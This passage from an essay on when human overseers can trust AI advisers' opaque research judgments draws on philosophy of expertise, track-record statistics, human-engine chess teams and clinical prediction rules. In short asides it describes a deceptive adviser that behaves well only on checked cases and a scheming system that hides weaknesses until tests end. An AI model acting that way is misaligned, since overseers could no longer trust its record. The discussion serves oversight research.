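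Lastly, the user may have evidence that the system may not have considered. For example, the team might know that the machines reserved for the higher-ranked experiment will be unavailable for two months. Lange suggests that the user either tell the system and ask for a new assessment, or personally weigh the evidence against the system's verdict. Asking for a new assessment is usually better when the user is unsure how much the new fact matters, since the system is supposed to be good at judging that.

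Lange describes the output of such a system as one reason among others, to be combined with the user's own. But his rule is closer to replacing the user's reasons, because the user defers whenever none of the four grounds applies. The rule also sets no threshold for the evidence on the fourth ground. It needs a figure like the 3.9 to 1 in the example, because a user who departed from the system over every overlooked detail would soon lose the benefit of its record.

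It also depends on users still being able to recognise the four grounds. Lackey warns that someone who has long relied on an authority, and then discovers it was a bad one, will have collected little evidence of their own. Lange hopes that looking out for exceptions will keep experts in practice, but a busy overseer may stop looking after the first few hundred correct verdicts. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the requirements for deference. Those that come close are narrow, such as medical imaging systems that have passed clinical validation and give doctors a way to query odd results.

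### How a novice can choose an expert

All of this assumes that the overseer knows which adviser is the better judge. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, asks how a novice could know this. When two experts disagree, the novice can't decide between them by assessing the evidence, since someone who could do that would hardly need the experts. Goldman listed five other things the novice can use: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many further experts agree, what qualified people think of them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

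He was most hopeful about the last, an expert's track record. A novice can't follow the calculations used to predict an eclipse, but can see whether it happens. An expert who gets many such predictions right must know something, even if the novice never learns what. The other four help less with AI systems. An adviser can argue well and be wrong, and agreement among advisers is weak evidence if they all learned from the same source, as ten copies of one model did.

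Goldman's eclipse also shows that a record needs results the novice can see without the expert's help. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who says that to identify real experts we need an independent check that is not itself controversial, and that we have none in morality. Fuzzy research tasks have a similar problem, because if competent researchers disagree about whether a result was important, they will also disagree about whether the adviser was right to call it important.

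Goldman separates the main questions of a field from secondary questions about what the evidence is and what prominent researchers think of it. This distinction helps explain how a system might impress an overseer for the wrong reason. A language model that can summarise every paper on detecting lies has shown expertise on the secondary questions, where the overseer can check its answers. That is weak evidence that it can also tell which new method will work. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that had studied a topic thoroughly still made poor choices.

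Lackey thinks we should choose experts by more than their records. She sees an expert as an adviser, like an expert witness in a trial, whose job includes explaining the matter and answering questions. Even someone who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can tell which explains things more clearly. Clear explanation is a virtue in an adviser who gives their real reasons, but choosing AI advisers this way is risky because language models can write clear explanations for verdicts they reached in some other way.

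Lackey's account does identify something that a record can't supply, which is the ability to answer questions about a judgment. In one of her examples, an oncologist learns from a reliable colleague that a patient has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist has seen none of the test results and tells the patient the diagnosis on her colleague's word alone. Lackey allows that the oncologist may know that the diagnosis is true. But she can't answer the patient's questions about it, so she is in no position to assert it as an expert. A safety officer would be in the same position if she told a company's board that a new model is safe because an AI system with an excellent record judged it so.

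### Whether an opaque method can justify belief

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. For example, we trust our eyesight without knowing much about the retina. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this view to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). No human can follow all the steps of a large simulation, but they argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results if they have grounds for thinking it is reliable. Those grounds can include tests of the code, comparisons of its results with measurements, checks that the results hold up when the assumptions change a little, the history of similar simulations, and the knowledge of the experts who built it. Durán and Karin Jongsma later made a similar case for medical AI, and Lange cites them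 for the claim that trust in AI depends more on reliable outputs than on transparency.

If they are right, illegibility alone does not rule out justified deference. The reply is convincing up to a point, since rejecting it would mean giving up most of what we believe on the basis of instruments. But a climate simulation rests on physical equations that people wrote down and understand, and scientists can test its parts separately against the world. Nobody has such equations for a language model's research judgment, so the case for deferring to it rests mostly on its record of past verdicts.

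Whether a method is reliable can also depend on which class of cases we judge it on. Someone who knew only Fable 5's average on TASTE would think it slightly useful on every kind of pair, but on one kind it did worse than guessing. So the philosophical question of whether opaque methods can justify belief leads to the practical question of how to put together a record.

### What a record must contain

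First, someone must have scored the verdicts against outcomes without relying on the adviser. In the opening case, the team says that the system's rankings usually turned out right. But if the team ran only the experiment that the system ranked higher in each pair, it can't know this. It knows that the recommended experiments went well, but the rejected ones might have gone better. To find out, the team would have to run both experiments in some pairs, preferably chosen at random.

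Overseers should also check how much better the system scores than a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common outcome or always preferring the newer method. If nine out of ten new ideas fail, a system that predicts failure every time will be right 90% of the time but useless.

The past cases must be like the new one. The small model trained on public leaderboards, for example, lost much of its accuracy on comparisons from other fields. A year of good rankings of cheap experiments may be weak evidence for a ranking of two expensive ones if those use methods that nobody tried that year.

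For a record to justify deference, neither the cases nor the adviser can have been selected for their success. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 systems on ten yes-or-no questions, and all of them guess. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will get nine or more right. If the laboratory reports only that system, its record will look like that of the 90% adviser. The laboratory can correct for this by testing the system again on new questions. Selection can also favor an adviser in less obvious ways, for example if the team forgets the rankings it didn't act on.

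Even an unselected record can be too short to estimate accuracy precisely. With nine right answers out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for true accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The interval narrows to about 82% to 95% with ninety right out of a hundred.

The last requirement is calibration, which means that the adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, claims it gives an 80% chance come true 80% of the time. An overall accuracy of 90% can hide large differences between verdicts. Suppose a calibrated adviser is 98% sure of 80 verdicts and 58% sure of another 20. It will be right about 90 times in all. If the overseer is still right 70% of the time on every kind of question, and the errors are independent, the overseer should prefer their own answer when it conflicts with a 58% verdict. To overrule a 98% verdict, the overseer would need further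 evidence favoring their own answer by more than 21 to 1. A calibrated adviser could also abstain when it should, as Zagzebski's reply to Keren requires. But calibration alone isn't enough. A system that gave each of two proposals a 50% chance of being the better one would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the overseer choose between them.

### What a clean record rules out

For some decisions, an overseer needs to estimate an adviser's failure rate before anyone has seen it fail. Statisticians use the rule of three, which says that after *n* independent cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. An adviser that fails on a fraction *p* of cases has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through all *n* without a failure, and this chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So after 300 checked cases with no failures, the upper limit on the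 failure rate is about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

When a failure would do serious harm, the rule requires a very long record. Bringing the limit down to one in ten thousand would take 30,000 checked cases with no failures. Nobody can check that many verdicts on whether a new AI system is safe, because developers don't build that many systems. After ten such verdicts, all correct, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

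The calculation also assumes that the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Each new generation of models weakens this assumption somewhat, because overseers ask for a safety assessment just when a system can do things that earlier ones could not. A deceptive adviser would make the assumption false. In the philosophical literature, the title of *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* names a human counterpart, someone who uses an expert's standing to exploit people who trust it. If an adviser can tell checked cases from unchecked ones and behaves well only on the checked ones, then 300 clean cases, or any larger number, put no limit on its failures in the unchecked ones.

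### Which research judgments can be learned from experience

When the record is too short or the cases too different, an overseer can still ask whether the adviser has had the chance to learn good judgment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of confident people, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a human expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had long practice in it with feedback on how their judgments turned out. Chess players and fire commanders meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast political events many years ahead do not, however long they have been at it. Kahneman and Klein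 also agreed that an expert's confidence does not reliably show that the conditions hold.

Research judgment covers tasks that differ greatly on both counts.

| Judgment | Is there a regularity to learn? | Is there feedback to learn it from? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark | Yes, since a trained model can pick the winner about three times in four | Plenty, from thousands of published results |
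| What to try next when a training run keeps crashing | Probably | Within hours or days |
| Which safety proposal deserves four months of work | Unclear | Slow, and only for proposals that somebody carries out |
| Whether a model that passed an honesty test is honest | Unclear, and it may change from one model to the next | Rare and often indirect |
| Whether a new AI system is safe to use | Doubtful, as each system differs from the last | Late if the verdict was "safe", and usually none if it was "dangerous" |

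An AI system has a large advantage over human experts on the second condition. Wen and colleagues trained theirs on 6,000 pairs, more than most researchers will compare in a career. That may be why it did better than researchers who had spent years in the field. But more practice can't make up for missing outcomes. If developers train a system on human ratings because they have no outcomes, it learns what the raters approve of, including their mistakes.

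Feedback can also mislead when the judgment affects the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. A laboratory could produce a similar record without noticing. If it gives more computing time and its best engineers to the ideas its adviser favors, those ideas will tend to succeed, and the adviser will look like a good judge of ideas.

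Kahneman and Klein also noticed that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not others, and may not know where the boundary lies. An overseer should expect the same of an AI system. A system with good judgment about benchmarks and crashed training runs has a real claim to deference on those matters. Neither the system nor the overseer has had much chance to learn about the matters in the last two rows of the table. Researchers can create some practice by planting hidden flaws in models and asking the system to find them. There is little feedback so far on whether skill at finding planted flaws carries over to unplanted ones.

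## What a human adds beside a stronger chess engine

Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and for about twenty years people have worked with chess engines, programs that judge moves better than they do. An engine recommends a move and gives it a numerical score, usually without reasons. The human can play that move or choose another, and then see how the game turns out.

Even this simple verdict can mislead the person receiving it. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, explains that engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. They calculate it as if both sides will play the best moves from then on, which human players often fail to find. Barthelemy puts a player's chance of finding the best move at 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ is the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second best, and Δ₀ is the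 gap at which the player finds the best move 73% of the time. He sets Δ₀ at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners.

Suppose the gap is 50 centipawns at each of the next eight turns, counting both sides. An expert then has a 95% chance of finding all eight best moves, and a beginner has a 2% chance. A beginner could therefore easily lose after playing a move that would win for the engine. Barthelemy's values for Δ₀ are rough estimates from earlier research, and he didn't test players on the engine's recommendations. But the same problem could arise in research if a system recommended an experiment that only it could carry out well.

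### Help and synergy

A player who consults an engine will usually play better than before. That doesn't show that the player adds anything, because the engine might have done better still without the player. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate help to the human from synergy. If P(H) is the human's score, P(A) the AI system's score and P(H+A) their score together, then:

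- Help to the human = P(H+A) − P(H)
- Synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Synergy is positive only if the two together do better than either would alone.

In the earlier example, the overseer alone was right on 70 questions out of 100 and the adviser on 90. If the overseer always follows the adviser, they gain 20 points, but there is no synergy. If they depart from the adviser only on the 2 questions where the adviser made a definite mistake, the synergy is 2 points. If they keep their own answer in a random fifth of the disagreements, they still gain 16 points and may think the partnership is going well, but the synergy is −4 points.

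Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that AI assistance improved human performance on average, but that a human and an AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi also mapped 84 studies of chess reasoning from 2023 to 2026. Only seven tested for synergy, where the pair outperforms its better member, and none of those seven involved a language model.

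They also expect synergy on individual moves to become rarer as engines improve. A human beside a much stronger engine has few chances to improve on its move and many to make it worse, so they call the human an "asymmetric error channel". In the earlier example, the overseer was right in about one disagreement in five. If the adviser's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and the errors remain independent, the overseer is right in only one in 43. To gain anything, the overseer has to override the adviser in that one case and defer in nearly all the others.

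### When human-engine teams were winning

Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess in 1998, the year after he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Each player could consult an engine during the game but made the final decision on each move. The engine was supposed to calculate while the human supplied strategy. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov tied the first match 3–3. Since no engine played alone, the match couldn't show whether the humans added anything.

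In the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008, entrants could play as a human, as an engine or as a team of both, which players called a centaur. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight tournaments, although engines were already stronger than any human. However, lists of the winners credit the second tournament to Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Still, these tournaments are the best historical evidence of synergy in chess.

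The humans' contribution is less clear. An amateur team that knew chess software well won the first tournament ahead of grandmasters. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi, Kasparov later concluded that skill in managing several engines could make up for weaker chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared the same players' results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence. They suggested that the useful skills were technical, such as configuring the engine. But people who enter such tournaments probably all know a good deal about chess, so the comparison can't show that a beginner would have done as well.

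The advantage did not last. In a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur came third.

### Correspondence chess and the draws

Correspondence players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines freely. This gives humans the most time to add something to the engine's play, if they still add anything. In 2005 the German correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel won two games against the chess computer Hydra and drew a third. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) puts the share of draws in many correspondence tournaments at about 98%.

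Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022 with two wins and fourteen draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, and the other came from a blunder so trivial that the opponent must have entered the wrong move. Edwards (2023) confirms in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his wins resulted from a clerical error. He tied with three others on points and won the title by a quarter of a point on tiebreak, so he would not have been champion without that error.

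The sixteen finalists who did not forfeit played 120 games among themselves. The results table in Edwards's *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) shows four wins in those games, including one from the clerical error. The Spectator counted only one of the four as an ordinary win. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) says that 54% of the games in the 34th final, which began in December 2024, had finished as of August 2026, all of them in draws. The remaining games may include a win, since a player with winning chances has a reason to play on.

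These draws show that whatever humans add at this level hardly ever changes a result. They are often taken to show that the human has become useless, but we would also expect them if chess is a draw when both sides play well enough. A human might then choose slightly better moves than the engine without winning more games. Or every finalist might add about the same amount, so that nobody gained an advantage.

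Edwards thinks humans still matter. His two machines could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, yet he calls them "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves". His main example is a game from the final against the Russian player Sergey Osipov. Edwards let the engines run for five days or more on each move, and they often gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation. He chose among these moves by following his own plan to force one of Black's pawns forward. One stage of the plan took 37 moves. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

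The engines' evaluations left room for a human plan in that game, but the result doesn't show that the plan helped. A dozen moves may have the same evaluation because they are equally good. Some people believe they could draw against correspondence masters by running Stockfish, a leading engine, on a laptop, and Edwards challenges them to prove it. That would be a fair test, but he cites no case of anyone trying it. He does mention that Russian players finished near the bottom of a team championship after sanctions cut them off from powerful computers, but this is better evidence for the value of computers than for the value of people.

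Organisers have looked for ways to make the contests livelier. In November 2025 Nickel began a tournament to test a scoring system that treats some draws as better than others. ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists a rated division without engines among the ideas that did not win majority support in its rules committee. Neither change would show whether the human adds strength. To test that, organisers would have to let engines play on their own against people using the same engines and hardware.

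### An experiment with a simulated human

Shoresh and Loewenstein made this comparison with a simulated human called Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to predict the move a person would play. Its predictions are right more than half the time, and the version they used plays like a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. Neither looked ahead before choosing a move, and the first experiment used a weak version of Leela so that the two were about equally good.

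Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish. If both picked the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a separate program chose between their two moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested several such programs over 1,000 games each, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| A strong engine that compared the two moves | 0.48 to 0.50 |
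| A network that had learned which partner does better where | 0.54 |
| A near-oracle that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

Choosing at random gave a score between those of Maia and Leela, so simply mixing the two styles wasn't enough for synergy. All the other choosers achieved it.

The strong engine was another version of Stockfish. The team scored 0.48 when it looked only one step ahead and no more than 0.50 when it looked much further, although at its deepest setting the engine would have scored 0.94 playing alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the deeper search helped so little because the engine rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Maia and Leela had to play it instead, and they could mishandle a position that the engine would have won. Barthelemy described the same problem for human players.

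The trained network was given the board but not the two moves, and nobody taught it the rules of chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained it by playing out the rest of the game from each of the two moves whenever the partners disagreed. The network learned from the results to recognise when this team did better by following Maia and when by following Leela. It played much worse chess than Stockfish but made better use of the two partners than Stockfish did.

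The near-oracle played out each suggested move against a copy of the opponent, with the better partner making the later moves, and picked the one that led to the better result. No real player could know how the opponent will reply, so the near-oracle's score of 0.80 isn't a realistic target for a person. It does show that the partners' suggestions contained much better combinations than the other choosers found. The trained network achieved about a third of the near-oracle's improvement.

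Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and made Leela stronger in three steps. They strengthened the opponent too, so Leela alone always scored about 0.5. After the first step, the strong engine and the trained network still achieved synergy, and the strong engine now did better than the network. After the second and third steps, neither did better than Leela alone, but the near-oracle still did, even with the most unequal partners.

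So a much weaker partner can have something to contribute even when nobody can find a practical way to use it. The near-oracle followed the weaker partner only occasionally, which suggests the useful contributions were few but important. Shoresh and Loewenstein caution that the near-oracle's way of simulating games may also have favoured the stronger partner.

A real person differs from Maia in ways that could change the result in either direction. Unlike Maia, Edwards can spend a week on a position, test ideas with his engine and learn from the results. But a human player also has to choose between the engine's move and their own, and may find it harder than a program would to accept that their own is worse. In the experiment, a separate program made that choice.

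### Knowing where the engine fails

Freestyle players reported that knowing their engine's strengths and weaknesses was important. The experiment supports this, since the trained network did well by modeling its partners rather than by being the best at evaluating chess moves.

In the early years, a player could put much of this knowledge into words. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played the engine Deep Fritz. He won two games by playing quietly for long-term advantages that the engine's search could not reach. In a later game he sacrificed a piece to launch an attack, the kind of play that engines defend against best, and lost. The match ended 4–4.

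Engines were also known to misjudge blockaded positions. In a fortress, the side with less material sets up a barrier that the other side can't break through. An engine may report an advantage because one side has an extra pawn, even though that side can never make progress. Edwards describes a game, played before neural-network engines, in which engines favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a blockaded, drawn endgame. He instead chose a rook move that led to a different endgame, and won. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention collections of unusual chess problems that people can reason out but superhuman engines still fail to solve.

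Researchers found a more surprising weakness in Go, a board game that programs also play better than any human. They trained a second program specifically to beat a superhuman one, and it succeeded, even though humans could easily beat the second program. A program with a high average level of skill can still play badly in some positions, and the weakness may stay hidden until somebody deliberately searches for it.

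A human who knows about an engine's weakness can sometimes work around it without overruling the engine. Edwards prepared a bishop move for a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Engines rejected the move because it appeared to lose a piece. But when Edwards had the engine analyze a position several moves later, after a bishop sacrifice, it calculated that White was winning. He had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he knew which position to check. In Lange's terms, he gave the system evidence it had overlooked and asked for a new assessment.

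As engines improve, their weaknesses become harder to describe. A 1982 study found that machines were better at tactics and humans were better at positions that depended on pawn structure, a rule a player can remember. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar rules in their trained network's choices. They compared the positions where it chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, using familiar features such as the number of pieces and the freedom of the king. No single feature made much difference. A second network that used all the features together still achieved synergy, with a score of 0.47, but a simple weighted sum of them learned to pick the same partner every time.

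Even the judgment about when to trust the engine was therefore largely illegible. A person who used the trained network to decide when to follow Leela would have to defer to the network. They could check its record, but they couldn't learn a short list of warning signs from the network.

Shoresh and Loewenstein still advise people to keep learning about the field in which they oversee a machine. They conclude that choosing well takes at least some knowledge of chess, because their network learned to attend more to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones. That pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it shows that the network learned some chess, not that it needed to. The case of Edwards and the bishop sacrifice supports their advice better, since someone who knew no chess wouldn't have thought to ask.

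### Where the comparison with research breaks down

Chess players can study an engine's weaknesses over thousands of games under the same rules, whereas an overseer of research keeps facing new questions, often with a new model. Even within chess, Shoresh and Loewenstein trained each network for one pair of partners and one opponent, and they leave open how to build a chooser that works for partners it wasn't trained on.

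The feedback is also much better in chess. The chess network learned from disagreements by seeing how the game ended after each of the two moves. A research team could copy this method only by running both experiments whenever it disagreed with its adviser. To test verdicts on whether a new AI system is safe, the team would have to release systems that the adviser considered dangerous. The result of a fuzzy research task is also often open to dispute, unlike the result of a game.

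In research, a human overseer may know things that nobody has told the AI system. A chess player has no such advantage, because the engine also sees the whole board. We therefore can't use the rarity of useful human moves in chess to estimate how often a human could correct a much better judge in research.

Stockfish also gives the same evaluation whether or not the player tends to follow its advice, and it gains nothing if the player accepts a bad move. But developers train language models partly on human approval, which can reward a convincing verdict over a correct one. The Go program's weakness was an accident, and researchers could find it by attacking the program repeatedly. It would be harder to find a weakness in a scheming system that recognised their tests and hid the weakness until the tests were over. Chess engines don't lie on their own, so researchers who use chess to study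 lying advisers have to introduce the lies themselves.

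## When people override a prediction rule

Doctors, judges and parole boards were choosing between their own judgment and a formula's prediction long before chess players had engines. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s. These fields resemble research more than chess does, because the person may know something the formula leaves out and some outcomes never become known.

A clinical prediction rule is a formula that turns a few facts about a patient into an estimate of risk. CURB-65, which Lim and colleagues published in 2003, estimates how likely a patient with pneumonia is to die within 30 days. The doctor gives one point each for confusion, a blood urea level above 7 millimoles per litre, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A 70-year-old man who is breathing 32 times a minute, but is thinking clearly and has normal urea and blood pressure,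 scores 2. Doctors usually consider home treatment for a score of 0 or 1 and hospital treatment for a 2, and they regard 3 or more as severe pneumonia. Among Lim's patients, fewer than 1% of those who scored 0 died, compared with more than half of those who scored 5.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. To predict who would succeed, he counted how many of 21 facts about each man, such as age and type of offence, were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

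The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of predictions by experts and by formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported in *Science* that the same pattern held across nearly 100 studies.

William Grove and colleagues then did a meta-analysis of 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. They left out any study in which the formula had information that the expert lacked. In most of the studies they included, the expert had extra information. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) counted a difference as substantial if it was about as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. By this standard,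 the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. The experts' training and experience made little difference to the results.

In the full analysis, published in 2000, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) later found that formulas were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous studies of mental health predictions.

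A formula can beat experts without being very accurate. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where the board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to what the parolees did over the next year (a correlation of at most 0.06). A formula predicted better, though still weakly, with a correlation of 0.22. It used three facts that the interviewers also had: type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules.

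### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should override a formula. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. You then learn that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. The formula left out broken legs because they are rare, but this one means he won't go. In the earlier disagreement calculation, 84% corresponds to odds of 5.25 to 1 in favor of the cinema, and the cast is easily strong enough evidence to reverse them.

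Each such fact may be rare, but there are many kinds, so together they could affect a good share of cases. This is the best argument for letting experts override formulas. Whether the policy works depends on how often experts are right when they override the formula.

Suppose a formula answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and an expert follows it except in ten cases. Each override either corrects a mistake or changes a right answer to a wrong one. The expert scores 82 if six of the overrides are corrections and 78 if four are, so the expert beats the formula only if more than half of the overrides are right. Since experts generally don't beat formulas, Grove and Meehl conclude that their overrides tend to be wrong.

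They think people see too many broken-leg exceptions because people remember the mistakes an override would have prevented and forget the right answers it would have spoiled. In the original example, unlike in most overrides, anyone can confirm that the professor is in a hip cast, and everyone agrees that someone in a hip cast won't go to the cinema. A parole officer who senses that a prisoner has changed may be wrong about the change and about its effect on reoffending.

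An overseer who discovers that a test's answers were in a model's training data has a reason to discount the score. It is close to the reason for overriding a rule that predicts someone will go to the cinema when that person has just broken a leg. The overseer can show the overlap to a colleague, and both know that it makes a high score less impressive. A feeling that the result is too tidy has neither advantage, although it may be a good reason to look for an overlap.

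Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in their inference. Experts also disagree with formulas because they weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently. Experts' broken-leg overrides might be right more often than not, but these other errors could hide the gains. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that experts continue to override formulas in clear cases, but set a high threshold for doing so.

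In other experiments, people saw the rule first and could depart from it. In one that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants tried to pick the winners of a baseball award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers. Participants who knew a lot about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and did worse than participants who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Psychologists who were given a simple rule for interpreting a personality test also did worse than the rule.

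Dawes looked for exceptions that would justify overriding a rule when his department at the University of Oregon planned to screen graduate applicants by grades and test scores. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screening, then secretly added some who had failed it but had other strengths. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. Applicants who had passed had comparable strengths and better scores. This shows only that the screening would not have changed the committee's choices, because nobody could see how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

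### The expert was the illegible one

In most of this research, people could read the formula. A doctor who disagrees with a CURB-65 score can redo the sum and see which facts counted. The experts, by contrast, relied on impressions they couldn't fully put into words, and many defended those impressions as a deeper understanding of the individual.

An AI system with illegible judgment is like the formula if it has the better record, but nobody can follow its reasons, which makes it like the expert too. Meehl's findings therefore support preferring a judge with a good scored record to one with only confidence, but they don't show that an opaque system is safe to follow. Some of the 136 studies used sophisticated methods, including early artificial intelligence, but the best results came from weighted sums of a few facts. Such a formula also stays the same until somebody changes it, so last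 year's record still applies to it, whereas a language model's record may come from a version that its developer has since replaced.

The findings may even count against the AI system. If its judgment resembles an expert's intuition more than a formula, someone should check whether a formula can beat it. The team choosing between two experiments could score past proposals on a few facts, such as cost, sample size and whether a similar method had worked before, and see whether simply adding up the scores ranks the proposals as well as the system does.

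### A model of the judge

In a study published in 1970, 29 clinicians looked at patients' scores on a personality test and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then found the weighted sum of test scores that best predicted each clinician's judgments. Although he did not use the true diagnoses to fit these formulas, each clinician's formula predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician did, according to Grove and Meehl.

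This happens because people apply their own policies inconsistently. Suppose a clinician's policy, applied the same way every time, would correlate 0.5 with the true diagnosis. If 36% of the variation in the clinician's ratings is random inconsistency, the ratings will correlate only 0.4 with the diagnosis (0.5 × √0.64). A formula that captures the policy recovers the lost accuracy because it applies the policy consistently.

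It also leaves out anything in the judgment that a weighted sum can't express, such as a skilled reading of an unusual combination of scores. Dawes and colleagues say that this remainder had no relation to accuracy in the studies they reviewed. The improvements from modelling judges were small, but researchers repeated the finding in 15 studies. However, the experts' choice of weights may add little to the formulas' accuracy. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* distinguishes "proper" models, whose weights give the best possible prediction, from "improper" ones, whose weights do not. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had found that random weights did as well as weights copied from experts, provided each weight had the right sign, positive or negative.

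Researchers could test an AI system in the same way. They could describe a few hundred past proposals by features that people understand, fit a weighted sum of those features to the system's verdicts, and compare how well the sum and the system predict the outcomes of new proposals. If the sum did as well as the system, the overseer could use the sum instead, which is a rule people can examine and dispute. The sum might not show how the system reached its verdicts, but that would matter less because the overseer would no longer need them. If the system did clearly better, it would have some skill that the listed features don't capture, and the overseer would know roughly how much of its accuracy depended on that illegible skill.

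Some evidence suggests that this remainder could be large. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess experiment, a weighted sum of familiar features could not learn when to follow each partner. None of the 289 single shortcuts that Wen and colleagues tested explained their system's success at predicting research results, though a combination of features might. The gain from removing inconsistency may also be smaller for a language model, because users can easily ask it the same question several times, with the proposals in both orders, and average the answers.

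Another possibility is to keep the expert's observations but use a formula to combine them. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall rating did little to predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the ratings of the nine features predicted survival modestly well. An overseer could similarly ask an AI system to rate a proposal's data, controls and novelty separately, and use past outcomes to decide how much each rating should count.

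### How bail judges' overrides turned out

A weakness of the Pennsylvania parole study was that the interviewers might have been good at spotting the most dangerous prisoners, who stayed in prison and so had no chance to reoffend. Dawes and colleagues dismissed this as speculation. Thirty years later, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to deal with the same problem in bail decisions.

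NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarizes a study of a large city in the eastern United States where judges decide which defendants to release before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, then recommends release or detention. The judge sees the recommendation and can override it. In the study, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

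A lenient judge may accept the algorithm's ranking of who is dangerous and still override it to release more defendants. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what share would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

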